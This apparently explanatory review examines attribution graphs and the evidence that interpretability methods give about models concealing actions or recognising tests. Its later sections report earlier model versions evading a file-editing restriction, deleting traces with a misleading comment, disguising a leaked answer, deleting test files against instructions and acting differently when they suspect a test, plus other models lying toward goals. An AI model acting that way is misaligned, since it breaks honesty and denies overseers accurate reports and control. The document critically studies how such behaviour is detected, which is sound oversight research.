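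Pruning selects features by influence rather than by activation, so a weakly active feature can survive if the output is sensitive enough to it. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts and found that influence predicted the size of the effect better than direct edges did, and much better than a rule based on activation. But most weakly active features probably also have little influence, and the default graph leaves them out. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, excludes them even earlier by tracing connections only from the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, on the grounds that the others are unlikely to be important.

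That is a reasonable assumption about any one of them, but the small contributions may matter together. Suppose that 440 features act directly on a margin. Forty have an effect of 0.2 each, 21 of them for the answer and 19 against it. The other 400 have an effect of 0.005 each. Ignoring signs, the large effects total 8 and the small ones total 2, so pruning at 80 per cent keeps the forty and removes the 400:

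| Direction of the 400 small effects | Sum of the kept effects | Real margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half for the answer, half against | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| All for the answer | 0.4 | 2.4 |

In the second case, the graph keeps 80 per cent of the influence but only a sixth of the margin. A reader who sees only the pruned graph cannot tell the two cases apart.

The sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues, a forerunner of these graphs, had a similar difficulty. The method estimates the indirect effect of every SAE feature on a task and keeps the features above a threshold. Researchers then replace everything outside the circuit with average values and measure how much of the network's performance remains, from 0 (everything replaced) to 1 (the intact network). According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the circuits small enough for the researchers to interpret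 scored 0.21, so by this measure most of the performance depended on parts of the network outside the circuit.

Splitting makes the problem worse, because one concept may be spread over several features that each look unimportant. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. They deal with this by grouping related features by hand into "supernodes". In one graph, three different features respond to the word "Digital", and all three matter only because the word starts with D. But researchers usually form these groups after pruning, so pruning could remove a concept spread over dozens of very small nodes before anyone groups them.

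### Testing the graph on the real model

A graph describes the corrected copy, so its routes are only hypotheses about the original network. To test a route, researchers change some features in the original and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas strengthen features for Texas, which help promote "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, while features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The Texas features therefore contribute to the answer, although "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the completion. The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to "Austin",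 so the route through Texas is not the only one.

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, some of its features represent a rough sum, near 92, and others represent a sum that ends in 5. Together they point to 95. When the researchers suppressed features for the final 6 of 36, Haiku answered 98, so only the last digit changed. A rough-sum feature is therefore a good explanation of why Haiku answered 95 rather than 45, but a poor explanation of why it didn't answer 94.

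Most of these tests use stronger interventions than ablation. Researchers often set a feature to a negative multiple of its activation because setting it to zero changes the output too little. In one graph, suppressing a feature that promotes words with A as their second letter had a minor effect at −1 times its activation and a clear effect at −5 times. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need such large multiples because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

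Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Haiku that developers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One such bias favours chocolate in recipes, and when a user asked for the best ingredient for soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features related to these biases contributed to the answer through a pathway the researchers call "quite weak", and features active in any recipe contributed more. Even so, negative steering on the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

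The result shows that the weak pathway can influence the answer, but not that the answer depended on it. Suppose the bias features contribute 0.4 to a margin of 0.6. Setting them to zero leaves a margin of 0.2, and the model still answers "Chocolate". Setting them to minus their normal value subtracts 0.8 from the original margin, leaving −0.2, and the answer changes. To show whether the features decided the answer or only contributed to it, a researcher would also have to report the result of setting them to zero.

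Some of the agreement between graphs and tests is automatic. Because the tests also keep attention frozen, suppressing a feature nearly always weakens the features it directly connects to. A stronger test is whether the effect continues through several steps. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. Ameisen and colleagues also compared how disturbances spread through the corrected copy and the original. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (where 1 means identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Claims that a weakly active early feature influenced the answer through a long chain are therefore among the least reliable that a graph can support.

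### The right output by the wrong route

A transcoder may reproduce what a network computes without computing it in the same way. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread illustrates this with a layer that computes the absolute value of a number, using two neurons:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose the training data contain x = 3 many times. A transcoder could devote one feature to recognising 3 and returning 3. Its output would be correct, but a graph built from it would show the network recalling a memorised case when it was in fact applying a general rule.

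Cross-layer transcoders can leave out steps that the network performs, because their features can write directly to much later layers. If a network computes B from A and then C from B, a feature that reads A can write C's value directly and skip B. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical network with a known circuit. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections that gave the same behaviour. Common sparsity penalties encourage this, since skipping a step means activating fewer features. A write-up of the same project, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, adds preliminary evidence from real language models, where single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

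Ameisen and colleagues saw something similar with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". A graph from single-layer transcoders contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, and these features and features for Denmark also strengthened each other. Using cross-layer transcoders instead reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it misrepresents the mechanism if the original network does pass information back and forth between Copenhagen and Denmark features.

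Features just too weak to appear in a graph can cause another kind of error. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) studies graphs between TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features. Take k = 2 and three features with scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. An intervention earlier in the network lowers the second score to 2.8:

| Feature | Activation before | Prediction from the active features alone | Activation after |
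| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Second | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |

A graph of only the originally active features cannot predict that the third feature replaces the second. The paper reports far better predictions from a graph that keeps every later feature's predicted score and reselects the top k. But in a patching test, the more accurate predictions of feature activations gave less accurate predictions of the model's behaviour. Tracking borderline features more accurately may therefore not produce a more faithful explanation.

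Graphs seem to improve on noting which features are active together. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to image generators and tries to correct a built-in colour preference without damaging the object in the picture. Using features chosen with a graph corrected the colour more often, and destroyed the object less often, than using features chosen because they were active together. With one generator, SD3.5-medium, using features chosen with a graph still destroyed a third of the objects.

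### Two routes that nearly cancel

Tracing routes can reveal a feature's involvement even when ablating the feature has almost no effect. Suppose a feature F strengthens two later features, P and S. The route through P, which promotes the answer, adds 1.5 to the margin, and the route through S, which suppresses the answer, subtracts 1.4. Everything else contributes 1.0, so the normal margin is 1.1.

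| Intervention | Margin | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.1 | |
| Remove F | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Cut only the route through P | −0.4 | −1.5 |
| Cut only the route through S | 2.5 | +1.4 |

Ablating F gives a contribution of 0.1, which is the correct net effect but hides two active routes, each with an effect larger than the whole margin. The attribution score hides them too, because it adds the routes together and also gives 0.1. Unlike in a case of redundancy, no other part of the network needs to compensate for the loss of F, because ablation removes both of its effects together.

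An attribution graph shows F's connections to P and S separately. Because the influence measure uses absolute values, the two routes add up instead of cancelling, so pruning is less likely to remove F. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as a simpler alternative, but that would remove the suppressing route from the calculation.

The graph doesn't show cancellation within a single edge. An edge sums the contributions of every path between two nodes that doesn't pass through another feature, including paths through different attention heads. If one head contributes +1.5 and another contributes −1.4, the graph shows one edge of 0.1, which pruning may delete.

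F's net contribution of 0.1 is enough to show how much F favoured this answer, but predicting what would happen with a slightly different prompt requires the separate routes. For example, if a change of wording weakened the suppressing route by a fifth, to 1.12, F's net contribution would rise from 0.1 to 0.38.

### Parts of a network that oppose the likely answer

Some heads in GPT-2 small perform this kind of suppression, lowering the logit of "Mary" while the name movers promote it. McDougall and colleagues' *Copy Suppression* describes how one of these heads works. When earlier layers already favour a word that has appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. A plausible benefit is that the model becomes less likely to repeat a word merely because it appeared recently.

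*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) finds similar heads in a larger model. Two heads in layer 15 attend to the correct name but lower its score relative to the other name's. The researchers measured only each head's direct contribution to the logits, so the results don't show how the heads affect the logits through later layers.

Individual features can behave the same way. Lindsey and colleagues often found features in Haiku's late layers that are active just before a particular word but make that word less likely. One lowers the probability of "Austin" exactly when "Austin" is the likely next word. They suspect such features regulate the model's confidence but are unsure of the features' exact role. An analyst who saw this feature active just before "Austin" might easily name it "Austin" and cite it as a reason for the answer, even though it directly made that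 answer less likely.

The same features can also promote a wrong answer while helping to compute the right one. Haiku correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 directly promote the answer "9", but when the context contains a further step, they also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result. Removing the features for 4 + 5 would therefore remove both their support for "9" and part of the computation that produces 27.

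### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

In their best-known example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Some words were active in the network well before the model wrote them, and another was active though the model never wrote it.

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, although the researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. At the line break, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two possible final words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then promoted that word at the end of the line.

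Several interventions support this account:

- Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line, suited to ending in "habit".
- Suppressing both candidates and adding a feature for "green" changed the final word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect.
- Adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems made the line end in the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases.

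The injected word could override the rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", the model wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". One published example ends in "a timid hare" instead, so the injected feature may represent the animal as well as the word. Like other steering experiments, these injections don't show how much a naturally active candidate contributes when the model chooses another word.

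The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed this part of the line, so the plan for "rabbit" helps explain why the model wrote a simile.

The role of "habit" is different. Suppose that, at the end of the line, the "rabbit" features add 3.0 to the margin of "rabbit" over "habit" and the "habit" features subtract 1.8. These numbers are invented, and everything else is neutral:

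| Features present | Margin of "rabbit" over "habit" |
| --- | --- |
| Both | 1.2 |
| "Rabbit" only | 3.0 |
| "Habit" only | −1.8 |

The "habit" features explain why "rabbit" is only 3.3 times as likely as "habit" rather than 20 times. They also help explain what the model writes if someone suppresses the "rabbit" features. But they make "rabbit" less likely, so they are not a reason the model wrote it. The "rabbit" features are only part of the explanation for that word, because by the end of the line the carrot, the hunger and the comparison also make "rabbit" more likely.

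If the model writes "habit" when the "rabbit" features are suppressed, the rhyme and the sentence might have been enough to produce that word without the "habit" features. Suppressing both sets of features, with nothing injected, would help to settle this. If "habit" became much less likely than when only "rabbit" was suppressed, the "habit" features had helped to produce it.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may lack features for the other planned words, or the model may not always plan. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits in other language models, similar to those found in Haiku. In all these cases, the features for candidate words need not be weakly active. For example, the "habit" feature was unspoken, since the word does not appear in the poem, but it could have been strongly or weakly active.

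### Where the method gives no explanation

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the researchers believe they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. So the rabbit example is only weak evidence that a graph for an arbitrary prompt will be as informative.

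Sometimes the important step happens in attention, which the graph treats as fixed. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It didn't show how Haiku had identified 1945 as correct. Other experiments found "correct answer" features that were crucial, apparently because they directed attention to the right option. A weak feature that works this way could decide an answer without having a large edge anywhere in the graph.

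Error nodes can also hide nearly all of the computation on part of a prompt. In one test, a user used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the words that caused it.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them, and the model answers. An explanation of why it answered should mention this suppression, but the graph omits the suppressed features because their activation is zero. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Such a comparison can also show whether another feature has suppressed a weakly active feature from a much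 higher level. The weakly active feature's activation on the original prompt does not show this.

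## Claims about what a deployed model did not say

The explanations of "Sacramento" and "rabbit" each cover one word. Developers now use similar internal evidence to support a much larger claim, that a model knew it was being tested or knew it was hiding something, although its text didn't mention it. These claims appear in system cards, the documents in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Whether they are true matters because if a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, good test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in real use.

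Finding a deception feature among a model's active features does not by itself show that the model knew it was being deceptive, because a model that reads a crime novel also represents deception without deceiving anyone. Researchers have to show that the model applied the concept to its own action and not only to the text it was reading. If they claim that this knowledge explains the action, they also have to show that the model would have acted differently without it.

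### Reading the activity of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview devotes about thirty pages to the model's internal activity. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to this model because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, using a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They computed attribution scores only "in some cases", so a feature named in the card may not have a known effect. They also studied several early versions of the model, and the final version may behave differently.

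Anthropic's other main tool was an activation verbaliser, an earlier version of Mythos Preview trained to describe the activity at one token in ordinary language. Anthropic warns that the descriptions may include invented details, but counts repeated mentions of the same concept as solid evidence, especially when they occur at several tokens. Repetition doesn't rule out a consistent error, though, because the verbaliser is itself a capable language model and might recognise a scene as typical of safety tests even if the original model had not.

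The main findings about unspoken states have very different support:

| Finding | Evidence from internal activity | Intervention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier versions recognised that they were covering something up | SAE features and verbaliser | None reported |
| The model treated a search for credentials as risky | SAE features and verbaliser | Steering one of the features |
| The model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts | Verbaliser | None on those transcripts, but steering of related vectors in an earlier version |
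| The model thought about a grader during training | Verbaliser, with no matching SAE feature | None |
| Mood-like states affect destructive actions | Emotion vectors | Steering with the same vectors |

### What a 99th-percentile flag selects

Anthropic also used features to search training transcripts for worrying behaviour. An automated pipeline wrote contrasting pairs of texts for a list of concepts, such as deception, test awareness and distress, and the researchers used these pairs to choose SAE features. They flagged a transcript if a feature's maximum activation on it was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set. A Claude-based pipeline then grouped the flagged transcripts. The researchers discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and people read the most concerning of the rest.

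Flags of this kind normally pick out strong activations, where a feature's name tends to fit best. They are not evidence that the name fits at 3 per cent of the feature's maximum, or that the feature has any effect at that level. A faint activation can still be flagged if the feature is very rare. A feature active on only 1 in 200 calibration transcripts has a 99th percentile of zero, so any activation exceeds the threshold.

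A flag at the 99th percentile is also less unusual than it sounds. If 50 independent features each flag 1 per cent of ordinary transcripts, 39 per cent of those transcripts receive at least one flag. Longer transcripts also have more chances to reach a high maximum. If the parts of a transcript are independent of each other, one ten times as long as the calibration transcripts has almost a 10 per cent chance of a flag from a single feature.

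If the behaviour is rare, most flags must be false alarms. Anthropic's separate monitoring of its programming tool, Claude Code, found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts. If cover-ups were equally rare in training, one feature would flag about 10,000 transcripts in every million, and at most one of those would contain a cover-up. The flags are therefore useful for deciding what to read, but a flag alone is very weak evidence of a cover-up.

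In one flagged episode, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing became active. Anthropic took this to mean that the model represented its workaround as morally wrong. But the workaround was a valid solution to the task, and the feature might also respond to any awkward substitute for what a user requested. Checking whether the feature activates on plainly innocent workarounds would help decide between these interpretations.

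### Two cover-ups

In two sessions inside Anthropic, earlier versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then hid what they had done. In the first, the model got around a restriction on editing files and arranged for the traces to be removed. In a code comment, it gave a harmless reason for the removal that Anthropic calls technically plausible. While it ran the clean-up, features for strategic manipulation were active, and the verbaliser's output described an attempt to avoid detection.

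In the second case, the model accidentally saw an answer it was not supposed to look up. It submitted the answer and widened the confidence interval so the result would look less suspicious. Features for avoiding suspicion were active then, but they added little information because the model had written out its reason for choosing the interval.

Anthropic concludes that these versions were aware of their deception "even where model outputs and reasoning text left this ambiguous". The claim has since entered policy discussions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites the concealment features to help explain why such models are hard to control.

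The timing of the activations gives Anthropic's conclusion some support. In the second session, no concerning features were active when the model wrote the query that accidentally exposed the answer, but features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. These features were therefore not simply responding to the general setting, though they could still have been responding to the text, since the leaked answer entered it at that same moment.

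Anthropic doesn't report ablating or steering the concealment features in either session. A simple control would be to show the model the same transcript as a record of another agent's work. If the features were just as active, they would reflect recognition of a cover-up, whoever carried it out. The researchers could also remove the features just before the clean-up and generate many continuations. Suppose the model normally hid the traces in 60 of 100 continuations. If it still hid them in 58 after the removal, the features probably contributed little to the decision, unless other features carried the same information. A fall to 20 would show that the removed features had contributed.

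Anthropic interprets two other sessions more cautiously. When the model searched for credentials it had not been given, the researchers found signs that it treated the search as unsafe, but no clear evidence that it knew the search was wrong. When it tried to work around a safety block, features for secrecy and policy violations were active, but the verbaliser described the workaround as legitimate. The researchers concluded that the features tracked the act of evading a check rather than a belief that doing so was wrong. The same may be true of some features in the cover-ups.

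### Steering can reduce the same action in both directions

One feature active during the credential search represents unsafe and risky code. When the researchers steered away from it, the model tried ordinary methods without considering the search. When they steered towards it, the model also searched less, because it more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate positive steering increased the misconduct, and only stronger steering led to refusals.

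Anthropic suggests that such features make the forbidden idea more available to the model at low strength, and that their negative associations trigger a refusal at high strength. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the risky-code feature were all for negative emotions, which fits this account. But even the three closest had an overlap of only 0.13 with the feature, which accounts for less than 2 per cent of its squared length.

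If the account is right, strong steering can give the wrong sign for a weak activation's effect, as well as the wrong size. A researcher might find that the risky-code feature prevents misconduct at high strength, even though its weak activation encouraged the misconduct in the original run.

The findings about mood-like states have better support. The researchers took transcripts that ended in destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, cut them off just before the action and let the model continue. Steering with vectors for being peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. In transcripts without steering, destructive actions tended to follow higher activity along the positive vectors and lower activity along the negative ones, which agrees with the steering results.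 However, Anthropic derived these vectors from stories about characters' emotions, and the results don't show that the model knew its actions were wrong.

### Where the figure of 29 per cent comes from

Anthropic reports evidence that Mythos Preview considered, without saying so, that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. This figure comes from the verbaliser, though some accounts credit it to SAE features. The researchers removed scenarios that explicitly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. They then ran the verbaliser on the colon before each of the model's replies, where the model often stores information about what it will write, and graded the descriptions for signs of test awareness.

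The result depends heavily on the unit of counting:

| Unit | Share with signs of test awareness |
| --- | --- |
| Single reply | 7.6%, mostly unspoken (another 9.4% were ambiguous) |
| Separate conversation | 28.7%, unspoken |
| Whole investigation, with all its conversations | More than half |

The headline figure matches the row for separate conversations. A longer conversation gives the verbaliser more chances to produce a positive reading. If each reply independently had a 7.6 per cent chance of a positive reading, a four-reply conversation would have a 27 per cent chance of at least one.

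False positives accumulate in the same way, so the researchers also ran the verbaliser on real use inside the company. It found signs of test awareness in only seven of about 2,700 replies. At that rate, a conversation with four replies would have a 1 per cent chance of a false positive, far too low to explain the 28.7 per cent. But the replies came from ordinary programming sessions, whereas the tests involved situations such as a threatened shutdown or the discovery of unethical conduct. Anthropic acknowledges that false positives might be more common in real high-stakes situations.

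A second method gave less support. The researchers built a probe from prompts that did or didn't describe a situation as a test, and found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbaliser. They present four conversations that both methods flagged, with probe readings among the strongest 5 per cent. Two unrelated methods, one flagging 5 per cent of replies and the other 7.6 per cent, would both flag about 38 of every 10,000 by chance. Four agreements chosen from a large set are therefore useful as illustrations but add little support for the estimate.

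The rate also doesn't show whether the suspicion affected the model's behaviour. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that produced unspoken test awareness especially often and the others. That is mildly reassuring, but the scenarios differed in many other ways that could have hidden an effect.

### Suppressing test awareness

The researchers tested the influence of test awareness by steering an earlier version of the model. They used one vector for recognising a test, one for being monitored and one for behaving differently when observed. They subtracted a fixed amount of each vector in turn throughout the network, and repeated the procedure with vectors for unrelated contrasts, such as a train arriving versus leaving.

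Suppressing the test-awareness vectors made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour. The largest increase was in cooperation with human misuse. The average deception score rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with the vectors suppressed, the model misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

These results show that the vectors can influence behaviour, but not that unspoken suspicion improved the model's behaviour in 29 per cent of conversations. The researchers subtracted the same amount whether or not a conversation showed any suspicion. Subtracting 0.1 from a reply that contained 0.03 units of a vector would leave −0.07, which might represent a belief that the situation is real rather than no view either way. A closer test would remove only the amount naturally present and compare flagged replies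 with similar unflagged ones.

Anthropic did not test for an effect in two training episodes where the model seemed to think about a grader. In one, the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify test files, and its text never mentioned grading. The verbaliser described thoughts about a grader on roughly a tenth of the tokens. The SAE showed a feature for self-aware rule-breaking but none for graders. Anthropic trusts the verbaliser in this case and suspects that the SAE was too small to learn the relevant feature.

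That may well be right, since even some well-named features stay inactive when they should be active. But if researchers count an active feature as evidence for awareness and blame the SAE when no feature is active, no SAE result can count against the claim. The prompt in this episode had also told the model that most of its reward depended on passing tests, so the verbaliser might partly have been describing the prompt.

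### Later models and the critics

How often a model says it is being tested has turned out to be a poor measure of how often it recognises a test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on a measure of stated test awareness. Anthropic added that this result was hard to interpret because the model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so.

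Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.7 with the same procedure it had used for Mythos Preview. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, fewer than 1 per cent of transcripts in the main audit mentioned evaluation, but steering the model to suppress its representations of test awareness increased deception more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic had not fully resolved this before the release. It also had Mythos Preview review a draft of the system card. The review, quoted in *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, lists this finding among the concerns that received the most attention inside the company.

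Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview did. Data from Petri, an auditing tool, suggested the opposite, but Anthropic appeared confident that the Petri result was wrong.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's methods don't justify some of its confidence. It argues that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down, and that Anthropic underestimates the model's awareness of being tested. It also points out that most of the evaluators came from the same family of models, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions.

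Anthropic had accepted much of the first objection in its work on Mythos Preview. It noted that the model could do more reasoning without writing anything down, and it examined internal activity partly to look for such reasoning. It argued that a 29 per cent rate of test awareness was low enough, together with other evidence, for it to understand the model reasonably well, but conceded that making tests realistic was still a challenge.

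The third objection applies especially to the verbaliser, which is an earlier version of Mythos Preview. If both versions tend to see tests where there are none, comparing them won't reveal the error. Anthropic's human reviewers and outside testers provide a partial check on behaviour, but outside testers who see only a model's text cannot confirm that it suspected a test without saying so.

In June 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 again stated that interpretability work indicated awareness of wrongdoing during reckless or destructive actions. The card also introduced more detailed measurements of test awareness, and described that awareness as significant and not always spoken. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 placed the analysis of internal activity under the heading "Reliability of this assessment", alongside tests for deliberate underperformance. Under that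 heading, internal evidence serves mainly as a check on whether the behavioural results can be trusted.

Behaviour still matters a great deal in these assessments. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Thoughts that a model could put into words

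A claim that a model "knew but didn't say" something implies that the model could have said it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, describes a way to identify representations that a model can put into words. Most of its experiments are on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects what the model writes at that token and later. For layer ℓ, the researchers compute the matrix

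J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the stream at token t and h_final,t′ is the final stream at the same or a later token t′. They average over token positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a stream vector by J_ℓ, rescaling the result and applying the output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest scores show which words this activity would, on average, dispose the model to write.

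Averaging over prompts distinguishes a direction that generally raises a word's logit from one that does so only in a particular context. Suppose one direction raises the logit of "test" by 5 on one prompt in a hundred and has no effect on the others, while a second raises it by 0.5 on every prompt. Their averages are 0.05 and 0.5, so the lens ranks the second higher. Averaging can also hide effects that cancel out. A direction that raises the logit by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest has an average of zero, although it changes the logit on every prompt.

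Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction. The J-space consists of all combinations of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative weights. The J-space part of the residual stream never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the stream's variance.

To test whether this small part matters, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model wrote it. When they changed only the soccer direction, replacing it with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". In another experiment, they told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it and asked what it noticed. They added the direction for "lightning" while the model was reading this prompt. The model reported lightning at the appropriate point in its reply, but the word didn't appear earlier.

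They then split the vectors for many concepts into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of a vector's variance. They repeated the experiment in which they replaced one answer with another, and counted how often the new answer reached the model's top five:

| Direction used for the replacement | New answer in the top five |
| --- | --- |
| J-lens directions | 88% |
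| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

The remainder's success rate fell to zero when the researchers also stopped it from changing the J-space in later layers. This is strong evidence that the J-space part carries what the model can report. It is weaker evidence about the effects of the two parts at their natural strengths, because the researchers gave both the same length. With 6.5 per cent of the variance, the J-space part is normally about a quarter as long as the remainder, so equalising them makes it almost four times as strong relative to the remainder as it normally is.

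A concept in the J-space need not reflect an intention. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence, "orange" appeared in the lens. When they told it to ignore a concept, the concept appeared less often than when they told it to concentrate on it, but more often than with no instruction. Merely mentioning a concept could make it appear almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. A prompt that warns a model not to deceive anyone might therefore put deception in its J-space.

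A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. Given a passage whose next word had to be an adjective, the model supplied one, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked which part of speech came next. So if "test" is missing from the lens, the model may still be responding to signs of a test without having that word ready for use. The basic lens also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens.

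The most relevant result on test awareness comes from ablation. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues report that removing these representations could bring out malicious tendencies the model had otherwise concealed. This is better evidence than the activations alone, because it shows that recognising the test can help keep the behaviour hidden. It doesn't show how often this happens when the recognition is weak.

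Researchers outside Anthropic have begun to examine the work. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare the findings with the neuroscientific theory that inspired the work. The two exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, whose team revised the report partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience, and a claim about what it could report doesn't depend on the answer.

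### Representing deception and deceiving

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet and warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and lying are different things. A feature for deception could be active simply because the model is refusing to help with fraud.

The reverse also seems to occur. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla (2025) placed 38 models in a situation where lying helped them reach a goal, and models from every family tested lied. In SAEs for Llama and Gemma models, features with automatic labels related to deception were rarely active while the models lied, and steering more than 100 of these features did not prevent the lies.

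If Anthropic's monitoring had relied on features like these, it would have missed most of the lying. But Anthropic chose its features using contrasting pairs of texts, which may find better features than automatic labels do. A feature chosen this way can still respond to descriptions of deception, or to their usual vocabulary, and stay inactive when a model lies in neutral words. The cover-ups in Mythos Preview involved stealthy code and written reasoning about suspicion, and such a feature could respond to that text.

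In a second experiment, on compliance with insider-trading rules, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and compared overall patterns of SAE activations. Deceptive and compliant responses formed visibly different groups, so the activations contained relevant information that the labels didn't capture. However, the two kinds of response also differ in their wording, and this separation doesn't show which activations, if any, contributed to the deception.

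They call their results preliminary. Steering may have failed for several reasons, including redundancy and badly chosen features, so its failure doesn't prove that the models lied without representing deception. It does show that inactive "deception" features are poor evidence of honesty. Before relying on such features, active or inactive, an auditor would have to measure them on known lies and on truthful answers with similar wording.
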